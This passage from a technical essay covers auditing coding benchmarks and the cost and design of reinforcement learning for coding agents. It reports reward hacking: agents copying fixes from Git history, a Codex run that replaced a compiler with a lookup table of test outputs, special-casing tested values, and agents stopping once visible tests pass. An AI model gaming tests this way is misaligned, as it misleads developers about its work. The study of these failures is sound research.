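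The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, but a model can evidently write solutions that pass their tests. OpenAI also couldn't learn much about loose tests from this sample, since a model tends to pass those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, starts from all 731 public tasks. OpenAI used an automated filter to check the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, which flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed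 each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1 percent) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This 30 percent is a share of the whole benchmark, so it can't be compared with the 59.4 percent from the earlier audit. It also includes tasks with misleading instructions and tasks whose tests accept incomplete work. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received no further review, so any faults in them are missing from the estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit that used Claude to examine 100 random tasks, describes a case in which a correct solution must fail. A program had an operator meaning "is not one of", and a bug made it behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied the original tests, which require the wrong answer.

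The best way to find tests that are too strict is to run them on a second correct solution. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct repairs differed from the developers' own, so even small repairs often have more than one valid answer. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a modified reference solution that fails the existing tests. The agent checks that the modified version behaves the same as the original, then relaxes the tests until both versions pass.

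A new solver provides a second solution without being told what to vary, but it should be one that can't have seen the project before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A builder who used that model for the fifth step would have wrongly concluded that the instruction was complete.

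### Adversaries and leaked answers

In the sixth step, an agent looks for ways to pass without doing the work. Rajan had models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, giving them the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the start of the reference solution. An attack counted only if it passed and behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such an attack for 11 tasks. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs. A report that an adversary found nothing therefore means little unless it names the adversary, and a builder should use one at least as capable as the model in training.

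A task that can be cheated may still rarely reward wrong solutions. Rajan also examined 873 accepted attempts from a public set that other researchers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4 percent, the accepted code gave a different answer from the reference solution on a case described in the issue. A reviewing model classified most of these differences as harmless or unclear, and 6.9 percent of all 873 attempts as wrong fixes. One wrong fix made an exception for the exact value that the test checked. The attempts came from a model that had not been told to cheat, and reinforcement learning could increase the share of wrong fixes.

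The answer may also be in the workspace. Most projects use Git, which records every version of the code, and the containers for many training tasks include the complete record. The record then includes the repair as a later version, which the model can view with one command, even without internet access. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model in containers like this. The model looked at later versions in about 5 percent of its attempts early in training, and in 99 percent after 200 updates.

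They then tested Qwen3.8-27B on 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks, with access to later versions of the code and the internet. It passed 39, but in 19 of those it used a shortcut, mostly by finding the fix in the Git history. Without access to either, it passed 30 and took no shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions in this way.

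The builder should check that the clean-up has removed the shortcut. The script that Liu, Wang and colleagues use to delete the later versions carries on if one of its commands fails, so that a slow deletion doesn't ruin an attempt. As a result, one training run continued for 240 updates before anyone noticed that the clean-up was missing. They now check that no later versions remain. They enforce the network block outside the container, because an agent can change any setting inside it. Each container also tries a few forbidden addresses when it starts, and the attempt ends if one responds.

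### Why longer tasks are harder to check

A longer task has more requirements for the tests to cover, and a gap in the tests for any one of them can let an agent earn full reward for unfinished work. If the tests have a 95 percent chance of fully checking any one requirement, the chance of at least one gap is 5 percent for a task with one requirement and 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent, for a task with 50.

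A longer task also has more valid designs. Suppose an agent makes 50 design decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of conflicting with an assumption in the tests. A correct solution then passes only 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, of the time. Real gaps and conflicts aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. Closing gaps can also create more conflicts, because each added test may add another assumption about the design.

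Parity tests ease this conflict because they check only outputs. One task in SWE-Marathon has 68,186 of them. For other long tasks, Desai and colleagues point out that hiding every test may require extremely detailed instructions, because the agent gets none of the feedback a programmer normally has. They therefore provide some visible checks in most tasks and keep stricter ones for the final score.

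The fifth step also becomes harder to interpret. If a solver finishes a task 10 percent of the time, three attempts will all fail 73 percent of the time, even if nothing is wrong with the task. Desai and colleagues typically run about three trial attempts per candidate task, and reviewers read the records to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. The team also has an agent look for ways to cheat and revises any task where it finds one. In the 1,300 attempts of the final benchmark, 132 submissions contained a clear attempt to bypass the verifier, and none of them scored. This is encouraging evidence that the procedure works on tasks lasting hours, although the count would miss any cheat that left no trace.

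The percentages in the large audits come almost entirely from repairs of a few dozen lines, and no comparable audit exists for whole-project training tasks. Desai and colleagues cite SpecBench, a benchmark where the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests grows with program size. This result fits the argument, which is still mostly an inference.

### How far to trust an audit by a model

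A thorough audit by people is expensive. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time to repair or remove 480 tasks, which is about 50 minutes per task. Even then, a single round of attacks found an unearned pass in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. In one, the submission was a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. A builder with thousands of tasks will have to leave most of the auditing to models, but Rajan found that their opinions were often wrong when he checked them by running the code:

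- When he didn't show the attacking model the reference solution, 28 of the 91 patches it passed off as cheats turned out to be the real repair.
- Of 105 new tests that a model wrote to block known cheats, 65 rejected the reference solution.
- When a judging model said that a new test blocked a cheat, it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that could be decided.
- In one run, the judging model reported that 7 of 8 faulty tasks were repaired, and only one was.

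Rajan used small samples and models from one family, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the results still show which parts of an audit to trust. A model is useful for proposing a wrong fix or a new test, and running the code then shows whether the fix passes and whether the reference solution passes the new test. However, a fix that differs from the reference may be a valid alternative, so running the code can't settle whether it is wrong.

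In the Arctic-SWE audit, the scores came from running the tests, but a model decided which fixes were wrong and wrote the records of those decisions. The true number of tasks with loose tests could be higher than 5,351, because the model may have missed wrong fixes that would have passed, or lower, because some of the fixes it called wrong may have been acceptable. When the same model went back to the 5,351 tasks to strengthen their tests, it decided that 281 of them didn't have weak tests. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers found tests that accept incomplete work to be the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while agents found this in 4.1 percent. Agents may therefore be least reliable at spotting tests that let an agent stop early.

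A builder can measure such errors by having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they examine 100 of the tasks the model rejected and disagree with 10 of the rejections, the error rate among rejected tasks is about 10 percent, give or take 6 points. Sampling the accepted tasks is even more important, because the agent will train on them.

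## What rollouts cost and how the cost is reduced

After the audit, the developer pays for the agent's attempts, which can easily cost more than buying the task. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Prices near $20,000 are rare and apply to especially complex software tasks. Exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as a shared licence. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers then spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning.

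Desai and colleagues report that a single long attempt in SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars at the prices model providers charge. At $300 each, a GRPO group of eight attempts costs $2,400. Short attempts are much cheaper. The AppWorld agent described earlier, from *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), made 259,200 attempts averaging about 43 turns, and training took about 2,690 GPU-hours in total. *Athanor* (2026), which describes agents that run model-training experiments, gives $3.49 an hour as the median rental price of the kind of GPU it used. At that price, each AppWorld attempt would have cost about four cents, including the training.

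### Where the money goes

The developer pays for five things:

- the tokens that the model reads and writes on every turn
- the container, which stays open for the whole attempt
- any GPUs that the agent's own experiments need
- grading, by tests or by a judge
- training hardware that stands idle until the attempts are finished

In short coding tasks, the model takes up most of the time. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed 9,600 attempts that lasted around five minutes. The model took 5.6 seconds to produce a turn, the container took 1.05 seconds to carry it out, and the final tests took 8.9 seconds per attempt. The container was therefore idle more than four fifths of the time, which is why Liu, Wang and colleagues, in their work on Arctic-SWE, could run 252 containers at once on the spare capacity of a single training machine.

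Containers still become a large expense when there are enough of them. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares systems for running them and finds a difference of 19 seconds on a 150-step attempt, which adds up to about 5,300 hours of machine time over a million attempts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, states that training requires millions of containers running at once and that agents frequently crash their environments by accident. A crash seven hours into an attempt wastes all of that work unless the system has saved a copy it can resume from.

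Experiments can cost far more than containers. In Replica, each attempt gets a seventh of a GPU for at most an hour, so the 80 attempts used for one update take up to about 11 GPU-hours, or $40 at *Athanor*'s price. If every attempt needed a whole GPU for eight hours, one update would take 640 GPU-hours and cost about $2,200. A hundred updates would cost $223,000, excluding the cost of tokens.

Grading takes a few seconds when it only means running tests, but much longer when a judge explores the workspace. Falck and colleagues needed 240 judgements for every update, each lasting up to ten minutes, for a total of up to 40 hours of judging. *KLong*, on training agents to replicate papers, reports saving money by replacing PaperBench's official judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the freely available gpt-oss-120b. This also keeps the agent from training against the judge that later tests it. Both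 judges ranked three test models in the same order, but the cheaper one, using rubrics that an agent had written, gave GPT-5 a score of 60.7, compared with 52.3 from the official one. GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so raising every score by the same amount does no harm, but being more generous to unfinished work would. Three average scores can't show whether the cheaper judge does this.

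### Why tokens grow faster than turns

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the history of the attempt again on every turn. Let c be the number of tokens in the starting material, such as the instruction and the descriptions of the tools. Let g be the number that each turn adds, mostly the output of commands. The model reads c tokens on the first turn, c + g on the second, and c + (T − 1)g on turn T. Adding these up gives

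total input = T × c + g × T(T − 1)/2

With c = 10,000 and g = 500, the totals in millions of tokens are:

| Turns | Starting material | Growing history | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 12 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 39.9 | 44 |
| 672 | 6.7 | 112.7 | 119 |

Doubling the number of turns multiplies the tokens by 3.7, because the history is longer on each added turn. The last row uses the length of a real run, in which MiMo-V2.5-Pro built a working compiler in 4.3 hours with 672 tool calls, according to Xiaomi. That run was a demonstration, not part of training, and its values of c and g may have been quite different.

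Attempts in SWE-Marathon used a mean of 27.2 million tokens, a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. Reading made up nearly all of these tokens. A few enormous attempts pull up the mean, so a developer who budgets from the median attempt will run out of money. For eight attempts, a budget based on the median would be 61 million tokens, compared with 218 million based on the mean.

Much of this reading achieves nothing. Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use and found that the fifth using the fewest tokens passed 11.3 percent of the time, while the fifth using the most passed 8.3 percent of the time. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness, 32 percent of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call from the same attempt. Repeating a call can be sensible, such as when rerunning tests after an edit, but one attempt made the same call 877 times in a row.

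Prefix caching removes most of the repeated calculation. A model's computation for a token does not depend on later tokens, so if a call begins with exactly the same text as the previous call, the server can reuse the stored results and process only what is new. In the 400-turn example, the model would process about 210,000 new tokens instead of 44 million. At $5 per million input tokens, the published price of Claude Opus 4.7, the attempt would cost about $220 without caching, or about $23 with caching if reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

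The server has to keep the stored results in memory while the agent waits for its commands to finish, and changing anything near the start of the history makes the stored results for everything after it unusable. During training, each update also changes the model, so the stored results no longer match it. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that reusing results from ten updates earlier shifted a model's predictions nearly six times as much as rounding alone would. They therefore discard the stored results after every update and process the history again.

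Compaction shortens the history itself. When the history reaches a set length, the harness has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. In the tests for *From Repositories to Training Environments*, this happened at 80 percent of the model's limit, or about 210,000 tokens. The example reaches that length only at around turn 400, so compacting at that threshold would save no tokens in the first 400 turns. If the harness instead compacted after every 100 turns and left a summary of 5,000 tokens each time, the 400 turns would use about 15.6 million tokens, including the three calls that write the summaries, instead of 44 million. With further compaction at the same interval, the total would grow in proportion to the number of turns.

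A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, such as a requirement it hasn't started on. Terminus 2 summarised the history in 71 SWE-Marathon attempts, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9 percent of those without a summary. The summaries may not have caused the failures, because an agent that is already struggling is more likely to fill its context. Still, a developer can't assume that summarising the history will make a long attempt succeed.

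### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, called synchronous training, the model makes a batch of attempts, and the developer updates it when all of them are finished. Every update therefore takes at least as long as the slowest attempt. If the slowest attempt in each batch takes eight hours, 100 updates take at least 800 hours, or about 33 days. If the average attempt takes two hours, the hardware reserved for attempts is in use only a quarter of the time.

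Existing training runs depend on much faster updates than eight-hour attempts would allow. *CUA-Gym* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes runs of 1,000 updates in about five days, or roughly seven minutes per update. With eight-hour attempts, 1,000 synchronous updates would take 333 days. The *CUA-Gym* runs used about 23,040 GPU-hours for a smaller model and 61,440 for a larger one, which would cost about $80,000 and $214,000 at *Athanor*'s price. The attempts accounted for most of those GPU-hours, and the hardware that updates the model was comparatively idle. In *Athanor*'s experiments, waiting for the longest attempt left GPUs almost unused for 155 hours, about 12 percent of the time spent on GRPO.

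Asynchronous training avoids the wait by producing attempts and updating the model at the same time. LMSYS (2026), which develops open-source software for language models, describes how this works in a system called Miles. One set of GPUs keeps producing attempts. The trainer takes each group of attempts when it is complete, updates the model and sends the new version to those GPUs, interrupting attempts in progress as little as possible.

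The trainer then learns from stale data, meaning attempts that an older version of the model produced. A long attempt may even be the work of several versions. This matters because the update should make good actions more likely for the current model, which may no longer act like the one that made the attempt. Developers correct for part of this with a ratio for each token:

ω = probability under the current model / probability when the model wrote it

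If a token had a probability of 10 percent when the model generated it and has 15 percent now, ω is 1.5, and the token counts one and a half times as much in the update. If the probability has risen to 25 percent, ω is 2.5, and Liu, Wang and colleagues ignore the token. They ignore all tokens with ω above 2 because a few had values above 500, which could have distorted an update. They also discard a whole group of attempts if it is more than a set number of updates old.

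Scheduling can make the data much staler than necessary. Liu, Wang and colleagues used eight GPUs, two for updating the model and six for producing attempts. Their scheduler originally sent every turn of an attempt to the same GPU to reuse the stored history, regardless of how busy that GPU was. One GPU had 186 simultaneous requests while the others had 8. It ran out of room for stored results, and the share of the history it could reuse fell from 96 to 57 percent. Since a group can't enter training until all its attempts are finished, this GPU delayed many groups until they were too old to use.

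The new scheduler gives each group to the GPU with the fewest attempts in progress and limits how many each GPU can handle. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced it partway through a run:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per update | 22 | 11.6 |
| Minutes spent waiting for attempts | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Attempts discarded as too old, per update | 27 | 0.8 |
| Average age of the attempts, in updates | 3.1 | 2.0 |

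The training calculation itself took about three minutes in both cases. The fix nearly halved the time per update without changing the learning method, but the trainer still spent 70 percent of its time waiting.

These attempts lasted at most 90 minutes, and the rule about old data would cause problems for longer ones. At 11.6 minutes per update, the model changes about 41 times during an eight-hour attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues later allowed data to be up to eight updates old, or about 93 minutes at that rate. If the count starts when the attempt starts, this rule becomes an unintended time limit, because any longer attempt is discarded along with the other attempts in its group.

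A developer can avoid this by updating less often. With one update an hour, an eight-hour attempt finishes eight updates after it started, and 100 updates take a little over four days instead of 33. But the developer then needs many more attempts running at once. If each update uses 128 attempts and the average attempt takes four hours, 512 must be in progress at once. *Forge* (2026), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes the general difficulty as a conflict between speed, stable training and the freedom to use different harnesses.

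### Imitation first, then longer time limits

Few developers have published details of reinforcement learning on attempts that last hours, and *KLong* is one of the most useful accounts. Its agent could take more than 12 hours to replicate a paper, which made ordinary reinforcement learning impractical. *KLong* therefore began with imitation, then used reinforcement learning and raised the time limit in stages.

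For the imitation stage, the researchers collected thousands of attempts from a teacher model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the good ones. These attempts were too long for the student model's context, so the researchers split each one into overlapping segments. Each segment began with the task description and the part where the teacher reads the paper, so that the goal was always in the student's context.

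| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Before imitating long attempts | 38.6 |
| After imitation | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounts for 17.3 of the 24 points gained. It also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours. Imitation saves money because the developer pays for the teacher's attempts only once, and the student can learn from a single good attempt rather than a group of attempts with different scores. But it requires a model that can already do the work. Here the teacher scored 69.8, and the student remained below that even after reinforcement learning.

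In the later stages, the harness stopped every attempt at the time limit, and a judge scored whatever the agent had produced. This works because PaperBench's rubrics give partial credit. With a pass-or-fail verifier and a two-hour limit, every attempt at a task that needs five hours would score zero, and the model would learn nothing from it.

But partial credit also rewards unfinished work, and a short limit makes this worse. In the small rubric for the loss-function paper, the code alone earned half the reward. Suppose the code takes two hours and the experiments take three more. Under a two-hour limit, an agent scores highest by writing the code and never starting the experiments. An agent trained this way learns to do the first part of the job well and then stop. Raising the limit gives it a reason to continue, but it has to try running the experiments before training can reward it for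 doing so.

*KLong*'s scores rose most in the last stage, by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 in each earlier stage. This is consistent with the longer limit helping. But each stage continued from the one before, so the model had also trained more by then, and the benchmark has only 20 papers. Reinforcement learning improved results on other work only slightly, from 60.8 to 62.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 7 to 8 of 48 tasks on a hard command-line set.

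The long attempts aren't clear evidence of persistence either. The researchers disabled the tool for ending the task during the early part of each attempt, so the agent couldn't quit then.

Fixed time limits also introduced idle time. All the attempts ended at once and went to the judge together, so the hardware for producing attempts sat unused during judging. The researchers now start the next round of attempts during judging and carry unfinished ones over to the following round. This keeps the hardware busy, but the carried-over attempts begin under one version of the model and end under another.

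### What short limits teach

Many training runs limit each attempt to well under two hours. Liu, Wang and colleagues end an attempt after 100 turns or 90 minutes, and an agent that hasn't submitted by then scores zero. That is reasonable for the small repairs they train on. But as a training task under these rules, Xiaomi's compiler project would have ended after 15 percent of its tool calls and scored zero, the same as an agent that gave up immediately.

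An agent may not know it has a time limit. Desai and colleagues don't tell agents how long they have, and they point out that an agent with ten hours might reasonably plan its search and testing differently from one with two. In training, a hidden limit makes long plans risky because the agent can't tell whether it will have time to finish them.

Some developers save money by penalising long attempts instead of setting a strict limit on length. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried penalties on the amount the model read and the number of turns it took. At first the model did better than without the penalties, reaching 60.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified after 250 updates, but after another 100 updates it had fallen to 20.3 percent. A developer who stopped checking at update 250 would have concluded that the penalties saved money without hurting performance. When the researchers also penalised the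 tokens the model wrote, the score eventually dropped to 8.4 percent. They left the penalties out of their final method. The result may not apply to Cursor's penalty, which is gentler and grows more slowly as an attempt gets longer.

### Paying for groups with no signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the scores are the same, but the developer pays for those attempts too. If an agent completes a task 5 percent of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. The developer therefore needs about three groups, or 8/0.34 ≈ 24 attempts, to get one that is useful. At $300 per attempt, that is about $7,000 for a single useful comparison. Tasks that are too easy waste money in the same way:

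| Success rate on the task (%) | Chance that a group of 8 is useful (%) | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 104 |
| 5 | 34 | 24 |
| 20 | 83 | 10 |
| 50 | 99 | 8 |
| 90 | 57 | 14 |

An average success rate can hide how few groups are useful. If an agent always completes one task in twenty and always fails the rest, its average is 5 percent, but no group is ever useful. Real tasks are partly like this. Early in one of their runs, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 35.0 percent of attempts were in groups where every attempt failed and 16.6 percent were in groups where every attempt passed. The total, 51.6 percent, was 36 times what they would have expected if every attempt had the same chance of success.

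Larger groups are more likely to contain a success. At a 5 percent success rate, a group of 32 has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one. It therefore takes about 40 attempts on average to get a group with a success, but that group usually contains more than one. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, the agent scored 16.4 points lower with groups of 8 than with groups of 32. With groups of 8 it also made only a quarter as many attempts in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller groups or the reduced practice lowered the score.

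Another option is to give credit for milestones. Cui and colleagues give it when a step makes another test pass or opens a relevant file, so the model can learn even from a group of rollouts that all fail.

Choosing better tasks is cheaper still. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a task to have a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. But 64 attempts at $300 each cost $19,200, about as much as the most expensive tasks. This makes cheap proxies attractive, such as RepoFactory's score for size and coupling, which requires no attempts. Developers can use such a proxy to identify tasks that probably require a lot of work, but not to predict whether the agent in training will ever complete them.

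### Retiring tasks

The developer can also drop tasks based on their results during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues retired a task the first time all eight attempts in a group passed, or after all eight failed in three groups in a row. In a run with both rules, the share of attempts in groups that gave no training signal fell from 49.4 percent in the first 100 updates to 19.6 percent between updates 401 and 500.

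A model can forget tasks it has mastered after they are retired from training. When Liu, Wang and colleagues retested retired tasks, the average score of their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, had fallen from about 0.95 to 0.85 within 150 updates. Its score on SWE-bench Verified also fell by 8.6 points in the 200 updates after its peak. The training records barely showed the decline, because every retired task was still recorded as solved. A model with 9 billion parameters kept almost all of its ability on the retired tasks. Periodically retesting a sample of retired tasks would reveal forgetting and take little compute compared with training on all of them.

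Retiring tasks that the agent keeps failing is more dangerous for persistence. Suppose a task is retired after three groups of eight attempts all fail. An agent that completes the task 5 percent of the time has a 29 percent chance (0.95²⁴) of failing all 24 attempts. At a 1 percent success rate, the chance is 79 percent. The rule therefore often removes tasks that the agent can complete, especially those it rarely completes. Long tasks tend to have low success rates because the agent has more chances to make a mistake or stop too soon. The remaining tasks are ones the agent already finishes fairly often, so training on them does little to teach it to keep going.

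Retiring the failed tasks also made little difference to the final result. Liu, Wang and colleagues got an average score of 53.9 percent when they retired only mastered tasks and 53.2 percent when they also retired failed ones, a difference within the noise. In their main runs, they retired only mastered tasks. All of these tasks were repairs with a limit of 90 minutes, though, so the compute needed to keep the failed ones was manageable.

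A developer might set aside unsolved tasks that take a day of computing and try them again later. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended including some tasks with a success rate of zero, because they become learnable as the agent improves. But checking whether they have become learnable is expensive. Giving 100 unsolved tasks eight attempts each, at $300 per attempt, costs $240,000, and a task that the agent can now complete 5 percent of the time would still fail all eight attempts about two times out of three.

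## How tests shape what the agent treats as finished

When an attempt earns full reward, training makes every action in it more likely, including the final step of submitting. The agent therefore learns to submit in whatever states the verifier accepts. If no test covers a requirement, an attempt that skips it earns the same reward as one that meets it.

One task in the Arctic-SWE audit by Liu, Wang and colleagues is to add a property to a Python library. The property should report whether an import is explicitly relative, meaning that its name starts with a dot. According to the issue, `import foo.bar` should give False. The auditing agent wrote a version that looks for a dot anywhere in the name, so it gives True for `foo.bar`. It passed all 60 tests because none of them uses a name like `foo.bar`. An agent in training that submitted this version would get full reward, and the next update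 would make similar submissions more likely.

### Ten requirements, six tested

Suppose a task lists ten requirements, but the tests cover only six, and an attempt that runs out of time scores zero. The agent finishes within the time limit in 50 percent of attempts when it tries to meet all ten requirements, and in 80 percent when it builds only the six tested ones, because there is less to write and less that can go wrong.

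If the agent takes each approach half the time, 65 percent of its attempts succeed, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.65 × 0.35), or about 0.477. In a large GRPO group, the attempts that aim for all ten requirements then have an average advantage of (0.50 − 0.65)/0.477, or −0.31. The last column shows what happens if the tests cover everything:

| Approach | Finishes in time (%) | Average advantage, six tested | Average advantage, all ten tested |
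|---|---|---|---|
| Build all ten | 50 | −0.31 | +0.58 |
| Build only the six | 80 | +0.31 | −0.58 |

Even though the developer hasn't penalised long attempts here, the agent learns to leave out four requirements because working on them makes it more likely to run out of time.

Imitation has the same effect if the developer keeps every attempt that passes. About 62 percent of the kept attempts (0.8/1.3) would be incomplete. If the student copied that mixture, and the developer then filtered the student's own attempts in the same way, the incomplete share would reach 91 percent after five rounds of filtering.

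Raising the time limit would remove this pressure but would not push the agent toward the complete version. If both approaches finished 95 percent of the time, both would have an average advantage of zero, and the agent would keep whatever habit it started with. The complete version gets a higher reward only if some test fails when a requirement is missing.

The example also assumes that the agent can tell which requirements have tests. Suppose instead that the tests are hidden and cover a different random six of the ten requirements in every task. There are 210 ways to choose six requirements from ten, so an agent that built six at random would succeed in only about 0.4 percent of attempts (0.8/210), compared with 50 percent if it built everything. Leaving out even one requirement would reduce the success rate to at most 40 percent, because the missing requirement would be tested 60 percent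 of the time.

Gaps in the tests do the most harm when the agent can predict them, which is easy if it can see the tests. Even when the tests are hidden, it can learn over thousands of tasks that some kinds of work, such as writing clear documentation, never affect the score. Tests taken from pull requests also have predictable gaps because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to validate one specific change.

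### The same tasks with stronger tests

The closest experiment to this example also comes from the Arctic-SWE work. An agent strengthened the tests for 4,909 repair tasks whose original tests had accepted wrong fixes, and Liu, Wang and colleagues could use 4,889 of these tasks for training. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones, keeping everything else the same.

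The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every checkpoint compared. It solved 59.1 percent of the problems after 200 updates, while the model trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5 percent in 350 updates. Yet the model with the stronger tests appeared to learn less during training. By update 250, it had mastered 29.0 percent of its training tasks, with a task counted as mastered when all eight attempts in a group passed. The model with the original tests had apparently mastered 40.9 percent, or nearly 600 more tasks.

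Snowflake, the company whose researchers led the project, attributes the difference to patches that passed the original tests without fixing the bug. This probably explains much of the difference, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the first model's solutions were wrong, because the two models learned from different rewards and so produced different solutions. The stronger tests may also reject some correct fixes, although if this happened often, the model trained on them should have done worse on SWE-bench Verified. Running the first model's accepted solutions through the stronger tests would give a more direct estimate of how many were wrong.

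The strengthened tests weren't always much stronger than the originals, so the experiment may understate the effect. The agent added about four tests per task on average, but for 748 of the 4,909 tasks it added none that counted towards the reward. In most of these tasks it tightened an existing test, and in 114 its new test wasn't included in the score. Most comparisons in the paper use only one run of each version, and runs of the same recipe can differ by about 2 points. The consistent lead is therefore more convincing than its size at any one checkpoint.

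The share of mastered tasks doesn't measure test quality by itself. In another comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained one model on the 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit and another on 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed it. The first model scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher at all five checkpoints, but this time it also mastered more tasks, 35.3 percent compared with 23.8 percent by update 250. This is probably because many of the rejected tasks had tests that fail correct fixes, so the second model couldn't master them by doing good work.

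Each attempt in these experiments ended within 100 turns, and the benchmark consists mostly of small repairs, so applying the result to work that takes hours is an inference. The effect could be larger on longer tasks, because they have more requirements that the tests might not cover. But stronger tests also make success rarer, so the developer would run more groups of attempts that teach the model nothing.

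### SpecBench: features alone and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. A search program repeatedly sends a coding agent back to improve its work, usually for two to four hours in total.

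The agent gets a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification tells the agent that people will use the features together, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

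gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so those results were little help in telling good programs from bad ones.

The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues looked at the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so their result describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. This gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, such as from 5,000 lines to 50,000. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

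### Gaming or failure to integrate?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but an agent can produce a gap without gaming the tests. Suppose an agent builds every feature in good faith, and each one works in 95 percent of the situations in which the hidden tests use it. If failures are independent, a hidden test that combines four features passes 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of the time. If the visible tests check only simple cases and all of them pass, the gap is about 19 points.

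In some runs the gaming was obvious. For the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and training with those tests as the reward would favour it for the same reason.

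Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and never built the part that connects them. In the database with the 65-point gap, the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The agent had stopped once every visible test passed, even though there was work left to do.

It is harder to tell whether the agents could have done that work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added combinations of features to the visible tests. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent could connect the features once a test required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which looks more like a lack of ability. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, even though they did about as well on the visible tests. But the gap is an awkward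 measure here, because it also shrinks if the agent fails some of the harder visible tests.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. An agent that works only on what the visible tests check can evidently continue for hours without getting closer to a complete program. SpecBench only evaluates agents, so it can't show where this behaviour comes from, but a developer who used the visible tests as a reward would reinforce it.

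### Visible tests, hidden tests and no tests

Before each submission, the agent has to judge whether more work is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that its current work passes, p′ the chance after more work, and r the chance that the extra work runs past the time limit and scores zero. Continuing pays if

(1 − r) × p′ > p

If the agent can run the exact tests that decide its reward, and all of them pass, p is 1 and continuing can't increase the expected reward. But suppose stricter hidden tests decide the reward, and p is only 0.6. If another hour of checking would raise p to 0.8, with a 10 percent risk of running out of time, the expected reward from continuing is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is more than 0.6, so the agent should keep going.

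What the agent can run while it works therefore affects what it learns about checking:

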